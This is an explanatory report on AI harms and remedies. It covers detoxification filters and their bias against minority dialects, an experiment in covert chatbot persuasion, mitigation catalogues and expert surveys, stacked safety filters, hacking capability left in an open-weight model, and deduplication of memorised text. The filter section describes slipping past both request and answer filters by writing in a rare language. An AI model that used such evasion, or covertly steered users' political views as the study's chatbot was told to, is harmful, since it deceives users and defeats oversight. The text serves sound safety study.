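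Both figures describe the worst of 25 attempts. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a toxicity probability of 48% would mean that each one had about a 2.6% chance (1 − 0.52^(1/25)). Whether that rate is tolerable depends on the product. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, used the same prompts and scorer, and warned that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem in an application.

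The toxicity scorer, Perspective, was imperfect. Gehman's team judged 100 GPT-2 outputs and 100 web documents by hand, and agreed with Perspective on 80 of the outputs and 88 of the documents. Perspective's developers had trained it on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, which differ from machine-written fragments. A scorer with this error rate can still distinguish a very toxic model from a mild one, but it is less useful for comparing two mild models, because its mistakes may outnumber their toxic outputs.

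### Filtering the data, steering the output, training again

Gehman and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-2. The simplest blocked a list of offensive words. They also continued pretraining the model on about 150,000 documents, and the most successful version used only non-toxic ones. A third method, PPLM ("plug and play language models"), uses a classifier to estimate toxicity from the model's internal state and adjusts that state as the model generates text.

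The next year, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested filters on both training data and model output in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They removed documents with high Perspective scores before pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Separately, they had the model write up to four continuations, stopping at the first that a second classifier rated as very safe. In the table, the first three rows come from the GPT-2 experiments and the others from DeepMind's.

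| Remedy | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block listed words | 48% → 43% | Misses abuse that uses other words |
| Continue pretraining on non-toxic text | 48% → 23% | Further training |
| Adjust the internal state (PPLM) | 48% → 17% | 14 seconds per continuation, up from 0.2 |
| Remove documents scoring above 0.2 | 44% → 28% | 15% of the documents |
| Remove documents scoring above 0.05 | 44% → 17% | 78% of the documents |
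| Check the output | 44% → 5% | Up to four continuations for each answer |
| Remove documents above 0.05 and check the output | 44% → 1% | Both of the above |

The PPLM figure may understate toxicity, because the GPT-2 team sampled only 10 continuations per prompt for this slow method, and the worst of 10 is usually milder than the worst of 25. Even so, every method reduced the score, and human raters in the DeepMind study also judged the treated models less toxic on average.

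After the strongest treatments, human raters considered most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 for toxicity to be harmless. Of the strictest filter's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further would mostly have trained the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

### What a filter removes by mistake

A filter that seems accurate can still wrongly remove harmless documents in one dialect more often than others. Suppose a developer has a million documents, of which 2% are toxic, and a filter that catches 90% of the toxic ones. The filter also wrongly removes 9% of harmless documents in a particular dialect and 3% of other harmless documents. The dialect makes up 5% of the collection and is no more toxic than the rest.

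| Type of document | In the collection | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Harmless, in the dialect | 49,000 | 4,410 |
| Harmless, other | 931,000 | 27,930 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,340 |

Only about 36% of the documents the filter removes are toxic. Harmless documents are so common that wrongly removing a small share of them accounts for more removals than correctly removing most of the toxic ones. Accuracy is a poor measure for this purpose, because the filter makes the right decision 96.6% of the time, while keeping every document would be right 98% of the time.

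The 2% is realistic, since Gehman and colleagues found that 2.1% of documents in one web collection and 4.3% in another scored as toxic. In C4, the already filtered collection that DeepMind used, the figure was 0.6%. At that rate, only about 14% of the documents removed by the hypothetical filter would be toxic.

The filter reduces the toxic share of the remaining text from 2% to about 0.2%, while the dialect's share falls only from 5% to 4.7%. That small drop may understate the loss, because the filter probably removes the dialect documents with the most distinctive vocabulary, which are the most useful for learning the dialect. Some dialects are also scarce to begin with. African American English, for example, made up just 0.07% of the documents in C4.

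### Worse results for text by and about minorities

To test whether this happens in real models, researchers used loss, which measures how well a model predicts a given text:

loss = −(1/n) × ln p(w₁, …, wₙ)

Here p(w₁, …, wₙ) is the probability the model assigns to the whole text of n tokens, so a higher loss means a worse prediction. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering raised the loss on all kinds of text, but by different amounts. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412). After filtering, the loss was higher for actresses. Before filtering, the model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group in the test, but filtering raised the loss on that text the most. The loss on tweets in African American English, already high, also rose more than the loss on tweets in "White-aligned" English.

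Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 with four methods: further training on non-toxic text, output filtering, PPLM, and a second model that guides the first. PPLM multiplied perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Crowdworkers also rated the treated models' continuations of African American English prompts worse on topic, fluency and style.

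The paper traces the problem to the labels. Many of the people who label comments are unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for abuse. Much actual abuse also targets minorities, so the names of minority groups appear often in toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. All four methods depend on such labels, so changing the method did not solve the problem. Gehman and colleagues had warned in 2020 that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors.

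Loss can also fail to reveal a filter's bias. Welbl and colleagues show that an output filter that lets through any given text with a probability of at least ε can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. If a filter blocks three out of four passages about actresses, the loss on a 100-token passage rises by at most 0.014 per token, which is too little to notice. A small gap in loss therefore does not show that a filter is fair, although a large gap is evidence of bias.

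Automatic scores can also exaggerate a disparity. After the strictest data filter, Perspective gave a toxicity probability of 22% for prompts in African American English and 14% for White-aligned ones. Human raters found similarly low toxicity for both, though they saw only 100 samples of each.

These studies used models that are now obsolete, but newer filters have the same side effect. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a word list used to build C4 flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Alibaba's guardrail, Qwen3Guard, flagged 68% and 44%. One list of slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning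 cisgender people because it contains no terms for transgender people.

Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate in ordinary use, because it comes from two students who read 500 sentences, many of which the researchers chose because the systems disagreed on them. The filters also let through thousands of sentences that a guardrail flagged as harmful, many of them for privacy or intellectual property problems, which none of the four filters was designed to detect.

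### Clean data or a model that can recognise abuse

Since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether developers should remove toxic text before pretraining or deal with it afterwards. Supporters of removal argue that post-training may hide an ability without erasing it. Earlier research found that common post-training methods bypass the part of the model that produces toxic text, and that further training for a harmless purpose can undo the protection.

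*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) therefore proposes rewriting toxic passages in the training data instead of deleting whole documents. In a version of GPT-2, this reduced toxicity probability from 42% to 18%. Rewriting keeps the harmless parts of each document, although the program that finds the toxic passages can still mistake dialect for abuse. Some evidence from very small models also supports acting early. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models that learned human preferences during pretraining were less toxic than models that learned them afterwards.

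Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue for keeping some toxic text in training data. A model represents a concept such as toxicity roughly as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The team measures the overlap for concept i as the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j, where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, religion, a developer who steers the model away from one also suppresses the other. In a toy model, adding more examples of a rare concept reduced its overlap with others.

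They then pretrained models of one billion parameters on C4, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal state away from toxicity as it generates text.

| Later remedy | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
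| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model with toxic data was worse before any remedy but better with every remedy in the table, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have misjudged the data. The benefit varied greatly and was slight for training on example answers. Strong steering also noticeably raised the loss on ordinary text. The results for steering got worse again with more than 10% toxic data. The scores came from Perspective, so its biases affect them too. The best proportion of toxic data may be different in a model hundreds of times larger.

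*Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that how well filtering training text works depends on the harm. Filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that lacked that knowledge and were hard to tamper with. Filtering does not seem to protect against toxicity as lastingly, perhaps because a model has to represent harmful behaviour to avoid it. Another reason may be that insults consist mostly of common words, which no filter can remove, whereas a model is unlikely to reconstruct a laboratory procedure it has never seen.

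On this evidence, strict filtering suits dangerous knowledge better than abusive language. For abuse, a light filter followed by post-training looks better, provided the developer checks the finished model on dialects and minority topics. Many developers already do something similar. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data before pretraining, followed by separate safety training. There is no standard filter, though. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) identified eight strategies in a survey of 55 papers on language models and their data.

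### When the test setting inflates a risk

A measure can be accurate and still mislead if the test differs too much from ordinary use, a problem that also affects tests for sycophancy. Studies of political persuasion are a recent example. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. But Tadepalli (2026) pointed out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies, in which people talk to a persuader because researchers asked them to.

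In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot, let people use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

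Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Part of the explanation is that the covert message rarely arrived. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The effect on everyone is the product of two factors:

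average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

The instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on each of them was about 0.07 standard deviations. If the covert messages had been as strong as the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36), about five times what the researchers found. Low reach explains only a small part of the tenfold difference. The covert messages were also weaker, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing also mattered, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert messages were weeks old.

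The experiment does not show that covert persuasion is harmless. The participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, and even a tiny shift could decide a close election. On the other hand, it was supposed to be easy to change people's minds about basic income, and users still rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

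Velez and colleagues conclude that future evaluations should measure how often persuasive content reaches users, as well as how persuasive it is. They also recommend independent audits. An auditor could put the same political questions to a chatbot every week and check whether its answers change, without measuring anyone's opinions.

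## Choosing a remedy and matching it to a risk

An auditor who finds that a chatbot's political answers have shifted still has to recommend a remedy. The company could retrain the model, show users a notice, keep the chatbot off political subjects or withdraw it. To choose, a developer or regulator needs to know whether each option acts on the cause of the harm, how much harm it would prevent, how many people it would reach and what it would cost. Published catalogues list hundreds of possible remedies but are much less helpful for answering these questions.

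### What the catalogues contain

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) gathered 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, a bill and academic reports. They sorted the mitigations into four categories and 23 subcategories, although 16, such as "avoiding hype", did not fit any category.

| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategories |
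|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38), security of models and infrastructure (32) |

Testing, auditing and risk management account for 30% of the list. These activities mostly help a company detect harms. An audit of the legal assistant can reveal that it invents court decisions, but the number of invented decisions falls only when somebody changes the model, the product or the lawyers' routine. "Risk management" is also a loose term. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier draft of the same work, warns that an organisation could describe almost any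 step to identify or evaluate risks as managing them.

The counts are a poor guide to importance. Two documents, one from the American standards agency NIST and one from the British government, supplied 45% of the items, so the totals partly reflect how finely those two divide their advice. Most of the documents also focus on companies that build the most capable models and offer little advice for a clinic or a court.

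Anyone who starts from a particular harm needs to know which mitigations address it. Seven of the 13 documents link mitigations to risks explicitly: NIST's profile for generative AI, a draft of the EU's code of practice, a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a framework of corporate controls, an expert survey and two guides meant to support technical standards. Two others, the British guidance and a survey on safety practices, do so implicitly by naming a risk in the description of a mitigation. The International AI Safety Report, a risk-management framework, a paper on evidence in AI policy and California's Senate Bill 1047 make no link.

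An engineer may not learn what to build even from an explicit link between a risk and a remedy. For the risk that an AI system pursues goals in conflict with human ones, the framework of corporate controls gives the instruction "implement AI alignment validation system" without explaining what to build. Saeri and colleagues did not assess how well any mitigation works, what it costs or how it interacts with others, so their database cannot be used to rank remedies. It is most useful for checking whether a team has overlooked a type of remedy.

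### Invented facts in the NIST profile

NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as a companion to its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It describes 12 risks and tags each suggested action with the risks it addresses. One of the 12 is "confabulation", in which a system confidently presents false content, such as the legal assistant's invented decisions. The suggested actions for confabulation include these three, in paraphrase:

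- Check the sources and citations in the system's output, both before release and during later monitoring.
- Avoid drawing conclusions about performance from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal tests.
- Set minimum thresholds for performance and use them when deciding whether to release the system.

The advice on citations is the most specific, because it names what to check and when. An engineer could start work on it right away, but would still have to decide how many answers to check, who should check them and how many false citations are too many. The advice on anecdotal tests is sound, though an inspector would struggle to tell whether a company had followed it. The advice on thresholds is that a company should set a number, but it doesn't suggest what the number should be.

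A provider of the legal assistant could combine all three into a single release test. Before each release, lawyers would check every citation in the assistant's answers to 1,000 questions sampled from real use, and the company would delay the release if any answer cited a decision that does not exist. If the lawyers found no such answer, the company could claim only that the true rate is probably below 0.3%, because at a rate of 0.3% a sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

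NIST had a good reason to leave out numerical thresholds. The profile covers every kind of generative AI, and a threshold strict enough for legal research would be far too strict for a tool that writes bedtime stories. A regulator who wants to enforce the advice has to set thresholds for each use.

### What experts expect to work

There is little direct evidence on remedies. *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies* (Huang, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 studies, of which only 13 had investigated or validated a strategy empirically and the other 26 were conceptual. Researchers have therefore asked experts for their judgment.

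*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 of 303 invited specialists in fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure and discrimination. They rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures available to developers of large models would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and threats to public safety such as chemical or biological weapons. For each measure, the table gives the lowest and highest shares of participants who agreed across the four risks.

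| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Report safety incidents and share security information | 70–91% |
| Assess risks before release | 70–86% |
| Have outsiders audit the model before release | 62–87% |
| Protect whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filter dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Halt development or release at limits set by a third party | 51–78% |

These percentages are shares of experts and don't measure the size of the effect. If 86% think a risk assessment helps a little and 55% think a filter helps a lot, the filter may be the better choice.

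Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that the company carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions make the measures easier to compare, but they exclude the most likely ways for an audit to fail. An audit prevents harm only if somebody can delay the release after a bad result. Some participants pointed out that auditors have no standard methods and that a company's own assessors have an interest in releasing the model. For each measure, at least 91% of participants thought it was technically feasible, but only about six of the 76 worked in industry, and the question left out cost.

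Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) later surveyed experts on how much difference remedies would make overall. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part. For each risk within their expertise, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable within five years.

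They did this for two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for four of the 24 risks, and the relative reduction calculated from these figures.

| Risk | Current practices | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
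|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts estimated that, under current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five still exceeded 10% and none fell below 5%. The experts evidently believed that these mitigations would help a great deal but still leave risks that would be intolerable in aviation or nuclear power.

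These reductions can't be attributed to any particular remedy. The researchers kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short to avoid influencing the answers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, such as mandatory audits or a few more safety engineers. The highest risks also had the most room to fall.

The probabilities are uncertain. Specialists in a danger often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do, and some of the experts had nominated themselves. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that the risks overlap, so nobody should add up their probabilities. In a comment on Slattery's summary, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the figures would change if experts had rated the same harms from all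 sources. If a large cyberattack is likely with or without AI, a remedy aimed at AI can prevent only part of the danger.

Expert opinion is more useful for deciding who should act. In the Delphi study, experts rated users and the affected public as most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose models. That counts against remedies such as warning labels, which leave the work to the people with the least control. But neither survey compared a harm before and after a remedy, so surveys can help choose which remedies to test but can't replace the tests.

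### Estimating what a remedy would prevent

A rough calculation can show which facts a decision depends on:

harm prevented = likelihood × severity × coverage × effectiveness

Likelihood is the number of harmful events expected over some period, and severity is the average damage per event. Coverage is the share of those events that the remedy reaches, and effectiveness is the share it prevents among those it reaches. Subtracting this from the total gives the residual risk:

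residual risk = likelihood × severity × (1 − coverage × effectiveness)

Suppose lawyers in one region use AI to draft 10,000 court filings a year, and 2% of the filings cite a court decision that the AI invented, causing $5,000 of damage on average. The expected harm is $1 million a year. One remedy is an automatic citation checker in a specialist legal assistant, and another is a court rule requiring lawyers to attach a copy of each decision they cite. All the figures here are hypothetical.

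| | Citation checker | Court rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 40% | 95% |
| Effectiveness | 90% | 50% |
| False filings prevented, out of 200 | 72 | 95 |
| Harm prevented | $360,000 | $475,000 |
| Cost of the remedy | $50,000 | $190,000 |
| Net benefit | $310,000 | $285,000 |

The checker works much better than the court rule where lawyers use it, but most lawyers use other tools, as those in *Mata v. Avianca* did, so the rule prevents more harm. The rule also costs about $20 in staff time for every filing it covers, which puts the checker slightly ahead on net benefit. If the rule prevented 60% of the false filings it reached instead of 50%, its net benefit would rise to $380,000, well above the checker's. The choice therefore depends on the share of false filings the rule prevents, which nobody has measured. A trial in a few courts could measure it.

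The cost row should include any harm the remedy does, such as a toxicity filter's removal of harmless text in minority dialects. The calculation also doesn't show who bears the cost. Under the court rule, every client bears a small cost to protect the few whose lawyers would have filed false citations.

### Why a second safeguard adds less than its score suggests

Developers often combine remedies in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a chatbot has one filter for users' requests and another for its answers, and each stops 80% of dangerous exchanges when tested alone. The share that gets past both is:

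share remaining = P(request filter misses) × P(answer filter misses, given that the request filter missed)

Suppose a request filter and an answer filter each miss 20% of dangerous exchanges when tested alone. If their failures are independent, 4% of dangerous exchanges get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the answer filter instead misses half of what the request filter misses, 10% get past both (0.2 × 0.5). The answer filter could still catch 80% when tested alone, because it would do better on the exchanges that the request filter stops. If both filters missed exactly the same exchanges, 20% would get past both and the answer filter would add nothing.

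A request filter and an answer filter tend to fail on the same exchanges when developers train them on the same labelled examples, or when one trick fools both. For example, a user who writes in a rare language may get past the request filter and receive an answer in that language, which the answer filter cannot process either. Testing each filter separately does not reveal these shared failures, so the developer has to collect the exchanges that got past one filter and run them through the other.

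Two safeguards need not fail on the same inputs. In DeepMind's toxicity experiments, the strictest data filter and the output check together reduced the probability of toxicity to 1%, slightly below the 2% or so expected if each had worked independently. But the test used prompts from ordinary web pages, while people who want a harmful answer look for requests that get through and can try again when one fails.

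Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cite a proof that learning both robustly and privately is harder for a model than doing either alone. They call for systematic studies of how such safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict. People can create conflicts too, as when a careful lawyer stops reading the decisions because a citation checker shows a green tick.

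### What Moonshot's filter left behind

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published an unusually clear measurement of residual risk. It was preparing to release the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would let other people run and modify the model on their own computers. After such a release, the developer has little ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, as Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot therefore acted during training, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. It kept the model's general coding skills.

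Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts and tested both on exploiting real software flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts removed about a tenth of the new model's successes and about a sixth of its gain over the old one.

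How much protection that provides depends on the attack. If an attacker must complete five such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, the chance of success falls from 61% (0.905⁵) to 35% (0.81⁵). If the attacker can try each task three times, it falls only from nearly 100% to 97%. These figures assume that attempts are independent and equally hard, which is not true in real attacks, but they show why it is hard to estimate harm from a score on single tasks.

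The effect was probably small because finding a flaw in a program to attack it takes much the same skills as finding it to fix it, and Moonshot wanted a model that was good at programming. Filtering had worked better against biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because that knowledge is easier to separate out. Because the skills overlap, heavier filtering could also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

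Attackers who found Kimi too weak at hacking could also have switched to another open model. Constantin reports that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so even a perfect filter on Kimi would have prevented less harm than its score implied.

An outside test confirmed that a lot of capability remained. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes trials on three new "cyber ranges", simulated networks where testers can safely stage attacks. Kimi matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic had released in June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest range.

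Moonshot had said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". These results are compatible with that aim, because stronger closed models existed by then. But the aim allows open models to become steadily more dangerous as long as they stay behind closed ones, and in July AISI had put the gap at only four to seven months. A regulator might instead ask whether hospitals and water companies could withstand attacks that use the model, and a release could fail that test even if it met Moonshot's standard.

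### Fixing, restricting or not building

Moonshot compared two versions of a model that it intended to release. It could also have kept the weights private and offered the model only as an online service, where it could block accounts and add filters later. Or it could have chosen not to train the model. A team working through a catalogue of fixes can easily forget these options, because it has usually already decided to build something by then.

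A serious objection to matching harms with fixes is that some critics want less of a technology, and a list of fixes turns their demand into a set of improvements. Rismani and colleagues mention gender-classification software, for example. If critics object to any company assigning people a gender from their appearance, a more accurate classifier doesn't address their objection. The company can still present the improvement as a response to them and treat each fix as another reason to go ahead.

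Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide some evidence for this worry. They compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics, which has focused on injustice and present harms, with 1,780 on AI safety, which has focused on the risks of capable systems. They used a language model to classify how deeply each paper engaged with the other field, and checked 272 of the classifications themselves. About 95% of the papers did not engage in any depth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of "superficial co-optation", in which people invoke the other field's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities.

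The two fields also favour different remedies. Both study audits, data governance and ways to teach models human values. But methods that involve affected people in design appear almost only in the ethics papers, and monitoring a model's written reasoning appears only in the safety papers. A company that took its remedies from safety research alone would miss methods for consulting the people most likely to oppose the product.

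One reply is that refusing to build is also a remedy and can be compared with others in the same terms. It removes all the harm from one product, along with all the benefits. How much of the total harm it prevents depends on what other companies do. If one of five similar companies withdraws and its customers move to the other four, the total harm barely changes, whereas a law that binds all five could prevent most of it. Catalogues can include such options. Uuk and colleagues' survey included a halt at limits set by a third party, and more than half of the experts agreed that it would reduce each of the four risks.

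Specifying the harm can even strengthen the case for refusal, by showing that no available fix addresses that harm. Saeri and colleagues similarly say that catastrophic risks nobody can effectively mitigate might call for restricted deployment or a moratorium on developing the most advanced models.

A fix is therefore a reasonable choice when tests show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including to the people who bear it. The legal assistant could meet that standard with a good checker and lawyers who read the decisions. Restriction makes more sense when the harm comes from certain users or when the safeguards work only under the developer's control, which is why a company might keep a model with strong hacking skills on its own servers. If the harm lies in the intended use, as critics of gender classification argue, or if the risk stays too high under any restriction, the remaining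 choice is not to build the system.

A weakness of this reply is that it assumes somebody is free to choose refusal. By the time a company tests its fixes, it has usually spent the money and promised the product. To keep refusal possible, it would have to set the conditions for stopping before it starts, and give the decision to someone who does not profit from the launch. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation between the two fields, but concede that it might dilute meaningful governance in some cases, and they set aside disputes where the two sides' goals are incompatible. Gender classification may be such a dispute. If one side wants a better classifier and the other wants none, no mitigation will satisfy both, and a legislature or regulator has to decide.

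## Memorised training text: from privacy warning to deduplication

Critics and developers wanted much the same change to how models handle memorised training text, which was not the case with gender classification. A model memorises text when it stores it closely enough to reproduce it, so a phone number from an old web page can reappear in a chatbot's answer. Developers now routinely reduce memorisation by removing repeated text from training data, which is called deduplication. They adopted it quickly, mostly because it also makes models better.

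### From a few hundred examples to a measure

Weidinger and colleagues' example of GPT-2 giving out phone numbers comes from 2020 work by a team that included Nicholas Carlini and Katherine Lee of Google. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team found 604 memorised passages.

The team had to confirm passages by hand, so the count showed that the hazard existed but not how large it was. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured the extent of memorisation more directly, using models with public training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the text before it, reproduced its 50 tokens exactly. By this measure, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes.

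A model can also complete some passages it has never seen, such as a series of numbers. To allow for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same test to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on other data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the test passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile. Most of the difference must come from memorisation. But much of what models memorise is harmless, such as software licences and advertisements. Neither study measured how often leaks harmed anyone.

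### Why repetition matters

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, compared how often a passage appeared in the training data with how often models generated it. A passage that appeared 10 times came out about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If output rose in proportion to the number of copies, it would have come out only 10 times as often. The result fits a rough cubic rule:

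expected output ∝ (number of copies)³

Under this rule, removing half the copies of a passage cuts its expected output by seven-eighths, and reducing ten copies to one cuts it by 99.9%. The rule describes an average, so it can't predict whether a model will output a particular phone number. But developers could act on it by removing duplicates, without knowing which passages were private.

Repetition might only appear to cause memorisation, because much repeated text is also easy to predict. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, models were better at reproducing passages with 138 to 158 copies than those with 159 to 196. The first group consisted mainly of blank space.

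To address this problem, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models of one billion and eight billion parameters and inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into the training data. They randomly chose whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Memorisation rose with the number of copies, and because that number was random, the simplicity of the text can't explain the rise.

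### Finding the repeated text

Developers already removed identical web pages before 2021, but the same paragraph or advertisement can appear on thousands of pages that are otherwise different. Checking every pair of pages for shared text is impractical. C4, the web collection from the toxicity experiments, has about 360 million documents, or about 65 million billion pairs. Lee and colleagues used two faster methods.

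The first finds exact repeats with a suffix array, a sorted list of positions in the text:

1. Join all the documents into one long text.
2. For each position, take the suffix, which is everything from that position to the end.
3. Sort the suffixes alphabetically and store only their starting positions.
4. Compare each suffix with the next one in the list. If both begin with the same 50 tokens, that passage occurs at least twice.
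5. Delete the passage from one of the documents.

For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" must occur twice. Sorting places the copies of any passage next to each other, so the program can find them all in one pass through the list.

An exact search misses two travel advertisements that are identical except for the airports and dates. For such near-duplicates, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, a method from the 1990s. It splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five tokens, and defines the similarity of two documents as:

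J = runs that appear in both documents ÷ runs that appear in either

A program can estimate J without comparing the documents in full. It uses a hash function to give every run an arbitrary number, then keeps only the smallest number from each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to belong to any of their runs. The two kept numbers match when that run appears in both documents, which happens with probability J.

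The program repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the resulting numbers into b groups of r. It flags a pair of documents if all r numbers match in at least one group. All the numbers in a given group match with probability Jʳ, so:

probability of flagging a pair = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With 20 groups (b) of 5 numbers each (r), the program needs 100 numbers per document. If two documents have a similarity of 0.8, each group matches with probability 0.328 (0.8⁵), and all 20 groups fail to match with probability 0.0004 (0.672²⁰), so the program catches 99.96% of such pairs. Lee and colleagues used 450 groups of 20, which requires 9,000 numbers per document but separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones much more sharply.

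| Similarity (J) | Pairs flagged, 20 groups of 5 | Pairs flagged, 450 groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19% | 0.0005% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 99.5% |

Flagging a pair by mistake does little damage if a second check follows. For this check, Lee and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one document into the other, and treated the pair as duplicates only if their similarity on this measure exceeded 0.8. They then linked matching documents into clusters, the largest of which in C4 contained 250,933 documents.

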